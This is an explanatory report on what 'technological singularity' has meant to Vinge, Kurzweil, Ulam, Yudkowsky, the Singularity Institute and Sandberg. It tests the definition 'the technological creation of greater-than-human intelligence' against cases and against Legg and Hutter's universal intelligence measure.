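# The technological singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence: what the definition requires and what it leaves open

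## What people have meant by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technology changes human life so much that the past is no longer a guide to the future. Most accounts tie it to artificial intelligence (AI), while others tie it to enhanced human brains or only to very fast technical progress. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In 2025 and 2026, several heads of technology companies announced that the singularity had begun.

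The term "technological singularity" has never had one agreed meaning. The reference page of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, lists meanings that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* is one attempt to collect the meanings in between.

In one sense, the singularity is the creation by technology of greater-than-human intelligence. This meaning, which this report calls "the definition", is short enough to test a claim against. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used almost the same words in a lecture, *Technological Singularity* (1993). The definition does not require any particular speed of progress or effect on human life.

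Anyone judging whether the singularity is near, here, or impossible needs to know what the speaker means by it before weighing the evidence. Given the same facts, "the singularity has begun" can be true in one sense and false in another.

### The mathematical metaphor

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a finite, well-defined value. For example, 1/(T − t) grows without limit as the time t approaches a fixed date T. An exponential curve, such as a quantity that doubles every year, has no singularity because its value is finite on every date, however large it becomes.

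A single growth equation can produce either curve. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) discusses the equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the amount of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people find more. If φ is 1, knowledge grows exponentially. If φ is greater than 1, it reaches infinity on a finite date. If φ is 2, the solution is X = 1/(g(T − t)), which is the curve above up to a constant.

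An example with invented numbers shows how long the difference between the two can stay hidden. If knowledge starts at one unit and g is 0.01 per year, then after 20 years the exponential curve is at 1.22 and the other at 1.25, too close to tell apart in historical records. After 99 years they are at 2.7 and 100. A year later the exponential curve has barely risen, and the other no longer has a value.

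Hardly anyone expects progress to become infinite, as Sandberg points out. He complains that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He still sees a use for equations whose values become infinite in a finite time, because they can fit growth well for a while, until a factor they leave out becomes dominant.

Kurzweil does not rely on infinity either. *The Singularity Is Near* illustrates the word with the curve y = 1/x, but the growth rates that Kurzweil predicts stay finite. Kurzweil (2006) replied to a critic in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that the metaphor is the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. He also granted that "an exponential looks the same everywhere". The 2005 book emphasizes the "knee of the curve", where growth seems to turn sharply upward, but changing the chart's scale moves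 the knee of an exponential curve. Any date for the singularity therefore has to come from a threshold that somebody chooses.

### Ulam's report of von Neumann

The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history is in an obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote for his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them.

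The remark takes up one sentence among Ulam's memories of von Neumann's jokes and fondness for gossip. It is about acceleration and a break in human affairs, and it doesn't mention machines that think, let alone ones that think better than people do. Ulam doesn't return to it a few pages later, when he describes von Neumann's work on computing machines and his interest in the nervous system.

The wording is also Ulam's. He was summarizing a conversation and did not say which of the two men said what. Kurzweil prints the sentence as something von Neumann "was quoted as saying" and leaves out the phrase about changes in the mode of human life. Another small reason not to rely on the exact words is that Ulam wrote the article in haste, as he told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter sent with the first draft (Ulam, 1957). He had not yet corrected it, though he expected to have time for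 changes. The sentence is not evidence that von Neumann had views on superhuman machines, though he may well have had them.

### Kurzweil's singularity and its date

Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance supplies better tools for making the next. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see as much progress as about twenty thousand years at the rate in 2000. He also describes the period as the culmination of a merger between people and their machines that leaves no distinction between the two.

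Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, but he expects machines to match human intelligence earlier. In the questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that they will do so within a quarter of a century, or by about 2030 counting from 2005, and then soar past it. Asked whether that is the singularity, he answers, "No, that's just the precursor." He says the singularity comes later, after machines have redesigned themselves in ever shorter cycles, when people without enhancements can no longer follow technical progress. He expects the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was when he wrote.

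The definition applies the term "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which Kurzweil treats as a precursor to his own singularity. He places the two events about fifteen years apart, so anyone who quotes 2045 as his forecast for greater-than-human AI has the wrong year. Kurzweil's singularity, as he describes it, requires greater-than-human intelligence, but such intelligence could exist for years, or permanently, without his singularity happening.

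Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, changed the emphasis more than the substance. In it he calls the singularity an event in which people merge with AI by expanding their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. In 2005 he had introduced it as a period and emphasized the pace of change, though he also called it an event in places, and in 2006 he agreed that it was not a discrete event. He still dates it to around 2045 and still treats superhuman AI as a separate, earlier milestone. He tells readers that they are probably closer to the first superhuman AI than to his 2012 book, and closer to the singularity than to his 1999 book. For someone reading in 2024, that puts superhuman AI before about 2036 and the singularity before about 2049.

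In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said he was sticking with 2045. In MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he described a full merger with AI by that year and a millionfold expansion of intelligence. A reviewer in The New Republic's *The Prophet* finds his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That seems fair about his wording, which shifts between fast change, merger and the limits of human understanding, but less fair about the date, which he has kept for two decades.

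People in business sometimes use "singularity" in a much weaker sense, to mean little more than exponentially improving technologies disrupting one industry after another. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* distinguishes this from Kurzweil's sense, in which the disruption affects all of life at once.

### Three schools and nine meanings

The best-known attempt to sort the meanings is a short essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who identifies three schools of thought and gives each a core claim and a stronger one.

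The accelerating change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form of this view holds that change follows smooth curves and that forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong form adds that predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least that smart, so the future after that point is wholly unpredictable.

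The intelligence explosion school goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and includes Yudkowsky. Its members argue that intelligence is the source of technology, so if technology can produce smarter minds, those minds can produce still smarter ones. In the strong form of the argument, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces vastly superhuman minds before physical limits stop it.

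Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, describing the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts two of the strong claims. The strong event horizon claim rules out such predictions, and the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that progress would by then have far outpaced the old trend. Yudkowsky calls the usual mixture of these claims "Singularity paste".

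The definition covers only the first step of two of the three schools, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, which both begin with technology producing minds smarter than human ones. Vinge then adds a future different in kind, and Good adds a feedback loop. The core claim of the third school, accelerating change, doesn't involve such minds.

The same essay implies an objection to the definition. Yudkowsky writes that a school of thought needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition", and he faults an older proposal, that the singularity is the moment of fastest technological development, for giving no reason to care about that moment. The definition alone has the same gap, since it names an event without giving any reason to think the event likely or important. This would be a serious weakness in a theory of the future, but it mostly helps someone checking whether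 a claim is true, because there is less to check.

Sandberg cuts finer and finds nine meanings in the literature, listed below with a judgment on how each stands to the definition.

| Meaning | What happens | Does it involve a greater-than-human mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of more | No |
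| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes in Good's version, with the loop added |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Yes; this is the definition |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | Only if such a mind is the cause; rapid change may also be |
| Phase transition | New forms of organization appear | In some versions |
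| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | No |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | No |

Sandberg credits the fourth meaning to the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Sandberg attributes the confusion to writers conflating things that would probably happen at the same time but need not. Even Vinge's essay uses several of the meanings. Two people who use the same meaning from the table can still misunderstand each other if one imagines a single system pulling ahead within days and the other imagines a slow change in the whole economy.

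### AGI and superintelligence

According to AISafety.info, an introductory website, writers have used "singularity" inconsistently, and people who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) no longer use the term much. The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" often appear beside it or in its place.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Science Friday's interview gives Kurzweil's looser definition, a computer that can do anything a human can, which he expects by 2029. Superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought.

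The definition's threshold lies between AGI and superintelligence. An AI that only equals people is not greater than human, so AGI as such falls short, while superintelligence far exceeds the threshold. The table obscures this because Sandberg heads the fourth meaning "Emergence of superintelligence", while the Singularity Institute's sentence, which he gives in a footnote, refers only to smarter-than-human intelligence. A mind slightly smarter than any person would fit the Institute's sentence but would not be a superintelligence.

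The gap between AGI and greater-than-human intelligence may be small in practice. Kurzweil argues that a program able to pass for human in a strict conversation test would have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to hard mathematics would give it away. On this view, by the time AI equals people at what they do best, it will be far ahead of them at nearly everything else. Sandberg quotes Vinge's similar prediction that computers will probably be as smart as humans, "but only briefly". These predictions may well be right, but a company that shows it has built AGI has shown only that its system equals people, and would need separate evidence that it surpasses them.

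### Two scenarios that pull the senses apart

In a hypothetical decade, say the 2040s, the world goes through a century's worth of technical change, but no mind anywhere is smarter overall than a clever human. Doctors cure most cancers, solar power costs almost nothing, and factories retool every few months. Thousands of specialized programs do much of the work. One predicts protein shapes and another lays out circuits, but neither can do the other's job, and people still choose the problems and combine the answers.

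A period in which technology advances faster and faster is a singularity if the word means accelerating change, and it also fits Ulam's sentence. But it doesn't meet this report's definition until there is greater-than-human intelligence, however fast the pace becomes.

Suppose that a government laboratory, after thirty years of steady work, completes one machine that reasons better than any human being about every subject. It fills a building and uses the output of a power station. Neither the engineers nor the machine can find a way to improve on the design. Officials use it to check treaties and old proofs. The economy still grows at 2 percent a year, and after some months most people have stopped thinking about the machine.

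This case meets the definition from the day the machine first works, even though it involves no acceleration, no feedback loop, and nothing Kurzweil would call a singularity.

Sandberg's linear takeover model shows how machines could surpass human intelligence without their progress speeding up. Human intelligence stays at a constant level X, while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, a + bt. If human intelligence is 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points every year, they reach the human level after 45 years. This may still come as a shock, because people notice differences close to the human level much more readily than differences far below it. Steady progress can therefore go unnoticed for years and then look like a sudden leap.

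Proving that such a machine exists would not prove that progress will speed up. That takes a further argument, such as Good's for an intelligence explosion. A reader may still find the second scenario far-fetched, since it is reasonable to expect that any government with the machine would use it for research and that progress would then speed up.

### Proving one sense and announcing another

Most bad arguments about the singularity make this kind of jump. Kurzweil reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the sequel as it did in 2005. Suppose a speaker cites this figure and announces that the singularity has arrived. The figure is good evidence of acceleration in computing, but listeners who have the definition in mind will take the speaker to mean that a superhuman mind now exists, which the price of computing cannot show.

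People also make the opposite inference, from greater-than-human intelligence to accelerating change. A laboratory might demonstrate a system that outperforms experts in field after field, then promise in a press release that daily life will be unrecognizable within five years. The demonstration may go a long way toward meeting the definition, but the promise is a claim about accelerating change, and it fails in the second scenario.

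Skeptics make the same mistake when they argue that there will be no singularity because nothing in nature grows to infinity. This refutes only infinite progress, the one meaning on the list that almost nobody defends. Others cite ordinary economic growth as proof that the singularity has not happened. That is a better argument, because such growth is evidence against rapid acceleration across the economy, but it doesn't settle whether a greater-than-human mind is already running somewhere.

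A good way to catch an argument that shifts between meanings of "singularity" is to replace the word with its intended meaning, once where the evidence appears and once in the conclusion. If the two meanings differ, the argument is missing a step that the speaker has to supply.

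## The definition and its three conditions

Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to superhuman minds in 1983, and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, later put the idea into one sentence. The definition's wording comes from these two sources, as does a difficulty in applying it. Vinge treated superhuman minds as the essential feature in one passage, but in another he gave that role to a runaway process in which such minds produce still better ones.

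### Vinge's event

Vinge later told the magazine *Locus* that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote a piece of about 900 words on the idea for another magazine, *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

The first quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is from a piece Vernor Vinge wrote in Omni. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote, and when that happened, history would reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the center of a black hole. He was partly complaining as a novelist that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world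 intelligible. In this passage, "singularity" refers at least as much to the loss of understanding as to the new minds that cause it.

Ten years later, at a symposium that NASA sponsored, he put the minds first. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that a change comparable to the rise of human life was near. Its precise cause would be "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence". He listed four ways this might happen:

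- People build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only one of Vinge's four routes to the singularity is artificial intelligence in the usual sense, so reading his singularity as a forecast about AI alone leaves out the other three. He grouped the network and the interface as "intelligence amplification", which he thought was very likely to be much easier than AI alone, and he suggested that the Internet might be the first to produce greater-than-human intelligence.

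Vinge said he would be surprised if "this event", meaning only the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, occurred before 2005 or after 2030. He discussed its consequences separately, saying that progress would become much more rapid and might itself include the creation of still more intelligent entities. He also makes two predictions in the abstract, and a reader can accept the first while doubting the second. He predicts that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, and in the next sentence that the human era will end shortly after.

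A little later, Vinge says it is fair to call "this event" a singularity. By then he has used "event" three times, always for the creation of superhuman minds, so "this event" most naturally refers to that creation. But he has also just described an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control, and the phrase could include that too.

### Superhumanity or runaway

Vinge states the essence of the singularity twice in the lecture. He first does so just after quoting Ulam's sentence about von Neumann, who Vinge thinks was still talking about normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

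In the other passage, he imagines that no singularity happens. Computer hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work. The machines are very powerful, but nothing ever wakes up, and there is never "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity".

These two views can't both be right about a superhuman machine that never improves on itself, such as the one in the government laboratory described earlier. That machine is a singularity if the essential feature is superhuman intelligence, but not if it is runaway improvement.

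Vinge wrote the runaway passage deliberately. Both statements remain in *Technological Singularity*, a version of the lecture with many small cuts and changes of wording. He also relies on the runaway when he argues that the singularity will probably arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution.

Still, the case for superhumanity is better. In the von Neumann passage, Vinge distinguishes his own concept from a similar one by naming the feature that separates them, which is what a definition does. The hardware scenario contains neither superhuman minds nor a runaway, so we can't tell from it which he would have given up if he had to choose. In discussing that scenario, he also mentions that Gunther Stent, who had predicted a similar end of progress, accepted that transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset the prediction.

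Vinge's later remarks mostly agree with this. In the 2001 Locus interview, he again distinguished von Neumann's notion from his own and said that the fundamental reason for the singularity is that technology creates something smarter than human. In another interview, which Elon University quotes, he called his vision "very narrow". Once people make machines as smart as humans, he said, it is a small leap to machines smarter than any human, "And that's it." But he added that he chose the word "singularity" because everything beyond that point is unknowable. These remarks suggest that the singularity is the creation of the new minds, that Vinge expected the runaway to follow, and that he chose the name because of the unknowability.

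### The Singularity Institute's ruling

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. The same year, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explained the word as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) quotes a longer definition from the institute's website. In that version, the "event" is humanity becoming able to create such intelligence, and the black hole only explains the name.

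The institute's page *What is the Singularity?* gives the fullest statement of the definition. It begins, "The Singularity is the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence." A blogger copied the page in November 2010 without naming the source, and the future-studies website Explaining the Future quotes that first sentence as the institute's definition.

On that page the institute took up the question that Vinge had left open. It distinguished smarter minds from faster ones and from minds that improve themselves, and it expected much of all three. It calculated that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a year in 31 seconds. It also expected smarter minds to be better at building still smarter minds. Even so, it held that the "key moment" is the rise of smarter-than-human intelligence, because this makes the future unlike the past. "One mind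 significantly beyond the humanly possible level would represent a Singularity", and the likelihood of further improvements does not make that first mind less significant.

The clearest answer in the early texts is that a single superhuman mind meets the definition, whether or not runaway growth in intelligence follows.

It doesn't show that everyone at the institute always used the word that way. The same page has the Singularity "begin" with something small, as though the word meant the whole chain of improvements. The page also attributes to "the basic definition" the point that prediction breaks down, although the opening sentence doesn't mention prediction. In Yudkowsky's five-minute introductory talk from 2007, "the key idea" is that even a small improvement in intelligence makes the process accelerate.

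The institute had also founded a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2009, IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, reported that the organizers described the Singularity as an "event horizon" in predictability that follows the creation of strong AI or the enhancement of human intelligence. That description places the Singularity after the arrival of the new minds, so anyone who cites what the Singularity Institute meant should say which text they are using.

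### The three conditions

The definition has three conditions, and a case must meet all of them to count as a singularity. There must be a general intelligence, it must exceed the human baseline, and technology must have produced it.

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. The institute's sentence does not include the word "general", but it makes little sense without it, since a pocket calculator would otherwise meet the definition. A later document from the institute (MIRI), the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, makes this explicit. It says that machines were already better than people at chess, calculation and detecting underwater mines, but that a machine with greater-than-human intelligence would have to achieve goals more effectively than humans can, and in a wider range of environments, including social ones.

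The human baseline is the human or humans that a mind must surpass. The sources describe it inconsistently. Vinge spoke of machines smarter than "any human", while the institute's page uses both "smarter-than-human" and "significantly beyond the humanly possible level". The last phrase sets a much higher baseline because it includes people who could have been born but never were. For the cases below, the baseline is the most capable person who has ever lived without technological enhancement.

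The technology condition excludes prophecy and self-help. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, offered a rough test, which is that anything you do by pressing a button is technology and anything you do by chanting a spell is magic. He wanted to exclude the thousands of stories and rituals he knew of about something loosely like greater-than-human intelligence. He also ruled out brilliant ideas and new personal philosophies, because the intelligence "has to involve a hardware improvement". He probably meant that someone who has learned to think more clearly still has the same brain. He can hardly have meant to exclude a better program on an old computer, as the literal wording would, since AI is the first of his own examples of "serious button-pushing".

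"Creation" also covers improving an existing mind. The institute's page names genetic engineering and brain-computer interfaces alongside AI, and Penguin Random House's summary of Murray Shanahan's book on the singularity allows for enhanced biological intelligence.

| Case | Is it a general intelligence? | Does it exceed the human baseline? | Did technology produce it? | Is it a singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
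| A chess program that beats every grandmaster | No | Only at chess | Yes | No |
| A naturally born genius | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| A genetically enhanced thinker | Yes | Only if smarter than the best unenhanced person | Yes | Only if the baseline condition holds |
| A human-level AI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A superhuman AI that builds no successor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people have since counted such victories as progress toward the singularity. The science fiction dictionary quotes a 2011 New Yorker article that lists tic-tac-toe, checkers, chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and concludes that the Singularity "gets closer all the time". These victories may be evidence that a general machine will come one day, but a collection of programs that each do one thing is not a general intelligence. The article also describes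 the Singularity as the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind, if not stronger. The definition requires greater-than-human intelligence, so an AI that only matched humankind would not meet it.

If a girl born next year grew up, without technical intervention, to outthink everyone who has ever lived in every subject, she might change history, but there would still have been no singularity. As an unenhanced human, she would also raise the human baseline, so a machine that would have exceeded it before she reached her full powers might not exceed it afterward.

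Genetic enhancement is the most awkward case in the table, and it is easily overlooked because most discussion of the singularity is now about AI. Gene editing that made an average child brilliant would not meet the definition. If it produced someone slightly smarter than the smartest person in history, the literal wording would apply, though "singularity" seems too strong a word for so small a difference. The institute's "significantly" would exclude that case. If the child would have been exceptional anyway, technology would be only part of the reason she passed the baseline, and the claim would need evidence that she would not have passed it without the editing.

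A human-level AI only equals people, so it fails even if it transforms the economy.

The last row can help clarify what a speaker means by "singularity". Someone who says that a superhuman AI without successors would not be a singularity is using the word to mean the runaway.

One of Vinge's examples is harder than any of these. In 1993 he thought that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. If the two together are a single intelligence, and if the tests measure what matters, the singularity had already happened when he gave the lecture. He evidently didn't believe that, since he didn't expect it before 2005. So either the pair is not one mind or a top score is not enough, and Vinge doesn't say which. Anyone who argues that humanity plus the Internet is already a superhuman intelligence faces the same difficulty.

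### What a thin definition gives up

This definition specifies only an event, while some others also include its consequences. Transpolitica defines the Singularity as an unprecedented, radical discontinuity in human history that begins when AIs become comprehensively more intelligent than humans. Under that definition, enhanced people can't bring about a singularity, and creating a superhuman AI doesn't count as one unless there is also a radical discontinuity in history.

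One argument for the thin version is that people can apply it sooner. It is hard to determine whether a machine is smarter than any human, but testers could start on the day the machine runs. Historians tend to argue about whether history has undergone a radical discontinuity decades after the events.

The thin definition also makes forecasts about the singularity testable. If the singularity is only the creation of a certain kind of mind, "the singularity will change everything" is a prediction that could fail, whereas defining it as a radical break makes the sentence true whatever happens. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky asked religious believers to make a similar separation. They were welcome to think that the natural event called the Singularity would trigger Armageddon, as long as they kept separate names for the two. Secular forecasters could likewise keep the name "singularity"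 separate from the abundance or ruin they expect to follow.

The drawback is that the thin version may leave out the property the singularity was named for. Vinge adopted the word in 1983 to describe a future that nobody could see into. His 1993 lecture omits the comparison to a black hole, as a commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* noticed, but he still expresses the idea behind it when he describes a point "where our models must be discarded".

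Yudkowsky himself once treated unpredictability as part of the definition. In March 2000 the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal printed a letter from him, which he reposted as *Re: What is the singularity?* (2001). In it he objected to applying the word to any graph that goes to infinity, including a curve for world population that would do so in 2029. He said the word's true meaning was that greater-than-human minds appear and our predictions break down because of them. The thin definition keeps only the first part. If a superhuman mind arrived and the next ten years went roughly as forecasters had expected, Vinge could fairly have said that this was not what he meant.

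The thin definition is better for checking a claim, but it makes a misleading headline, because many people conclude from the word "singularity" that a rupture is coming. A word can outlive the reason for it without causing this problem. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut, and physicists kept it after they had split one, but nobody now concludes from the name that atoms are indivisible. A speaker who announces a singularity in the thin sense should therefore also say whether they expect the rupture.

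### What became of the word

The meaning of "singularity" began to change almost at once. In 1989 the magazine Analog published a story in which a character explains it as a time when technology will change too fast for people to keep up, and credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge".

The institute also used "singularity" in more than one sense. In a new *Singularity FAQ* on its website, the word meant the intelligence explosion. A reader pointed out that the FAQ's list of predicted dates mixed different events, and that Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 was very different from what Yudkowsky expected by 2060. The FAQ's writer agreed and revised it. The document later became the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which still gives Kurzweil's date but specifies that he means a transformation in human capability.

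Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, also had the word in its name. It teaches businesspeople and others about fast-moving technologies. Explaining the Future contrasted the institute's explicit one-sentence definition with the university's use of the word, which linked it more broadly with technological advancement. Vinge gave a talk at the university in 2012.

In December of that year the university acquired the Singularity Summit, and the Singularity Institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it would change its name as part of the deal. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the following month. MIRI (2013) gave brand confusion with the university as the main reason. Researchers had also told the institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that an organization's work can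 change over time.

The institute still held to the idea. The same announcement said its mission was still to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which keeps most of the old definition but omits the word "singularity". Yudkowsky did much the same on his own website. He wrote that the term had a much narrower meaning when the institute began and had since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations", so "forget the word". He then said that technology would soon break the upper bound on intelligence.

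The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*, objecting that people had used it confusedly in many senses and that it had taken on an "aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of those meanings and connotations had nothing to do with his argument, so he preferred more precise terms, chiefly "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence".

Those terms are more precise, but neither is a synonym for the singularity in the thin sense. An intelligence explosion would come after the first superhuman mind, if it came at all. Superintelligence is a stricter requirement, and the word "machine" excludes enhanced humans. People who have followed Bostrom's advice may therefore be making claims that meet the definition without using the word "singularity", and the only way to tell is to check those claims against the three conditions.

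## Deciding whether a mind is more intelligent than a human

Whether a mind is more intelligent than a human depends on how intelligence is measured and which humans the mind has to beat. The definition leaves both choices open, so two people can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a machine is smarter than a human because they have chosen differently, often without realizing they made a choice.

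### One set of scores, several verdicts

Suppose examiners give a human expert and an AI the same five tasks and mark each out of 100. The results might look like this, using invented scores.

| Task | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 70 | 98 |
| Writing software | 70 | 95 |
| Diagnosing patients | 75 | 85 |
| Negotiating a contract | 80 | 65 |
| Running a laboratory experiment | 80 | 57 |
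| Average | 75 | 80 |

The AI has the higher average score. If "more intelligent" means better at every task, neither is more intelligent than the other, because the human is better at negotiating and laboratory work and the AI is better at some of the others. If the examiners count negotiating and laboratory work double, the human wins by 76.4 to 74.6. The human moves ahead once those two tasks carry about 1.7 times the weight of the others, even though neither's abilities have changed.

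Giving every task equal weight isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the examiners drew up the list. If they split negotiating into two tasks, and laboratory work into two more, they unintentionally double the weight of each skill relative to every other task.

Averaging also treats a mark as worth the same on every task. If the theorem paper had been easier, so that the human scored 95 on it and the AI still scored 98, both would average 80, even though neither had become better or worse at mathematics. The every-task rule avoids this problem because it depends only on who did better at each task. However, under that rule, a mind that loses even one task cannot be judged more intelligent.

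### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known attempt to replace hand-picked tasks and weights with a principled measure is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists, took the common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula.

In "Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence", an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent guesses the number of heads and gets a dollar when it is right. A good agent settles on guessing one head, and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

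The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π), read "upsilon of pi", is the universal intelligence of the agent.
- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
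- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the results for all the environments.

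An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million, so the agent's score in the simpler environment counts 1,024 times as much.

Legg and Hutter had to weight some environments more than others because there are infinitely many, and they favored simple ones because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. In an intelligence test, for example, the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a long polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls their work a conscientious effort at a definition but rejects the appeal to simplicity that motivates the weights.

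The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very well at chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue does badly at everything else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learning program, which keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats what worked. The basic program scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. That seems right for a measure of general intelligence. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

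Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter think the tests need to improve, but they don't see this as a flaw in the definition. They argue that mathematicians have a good definition of randomness even though nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern.

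Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built an intelligence test that used random programs for a simple machine as environments. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher.

A worse problem for judging claims about the singularity is that nobody yet knows the human score that a machine would have to beat. Legg and Hutter's formula could in principle rank any two agents on one scale. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but couldn't say how well people would do in complex ones, because so much of the brain is specialized for information from human senses. They even wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

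### The description language

K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the language the program is written in. Legg and Hutter call the chosen language, or strictly the computer that runs it, the reference machine. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most the length of a translator, because a program in one language will run in another if you put a translator in front of it.

That limit still allows large changes in the weights, because they depend on K exponentially. Even a translator of 20 bits, which is implausibly short, could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. A language with a very short expression for negotiating contracts would give that task a large weight, and the verdict could flip, as it did when the examiners changed their weights by hand.

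Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which one first move brings full reward forever and the other brings none. They choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9 percent of the total. Any agent that happens to make the right first move then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however clever it is otherwise. They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

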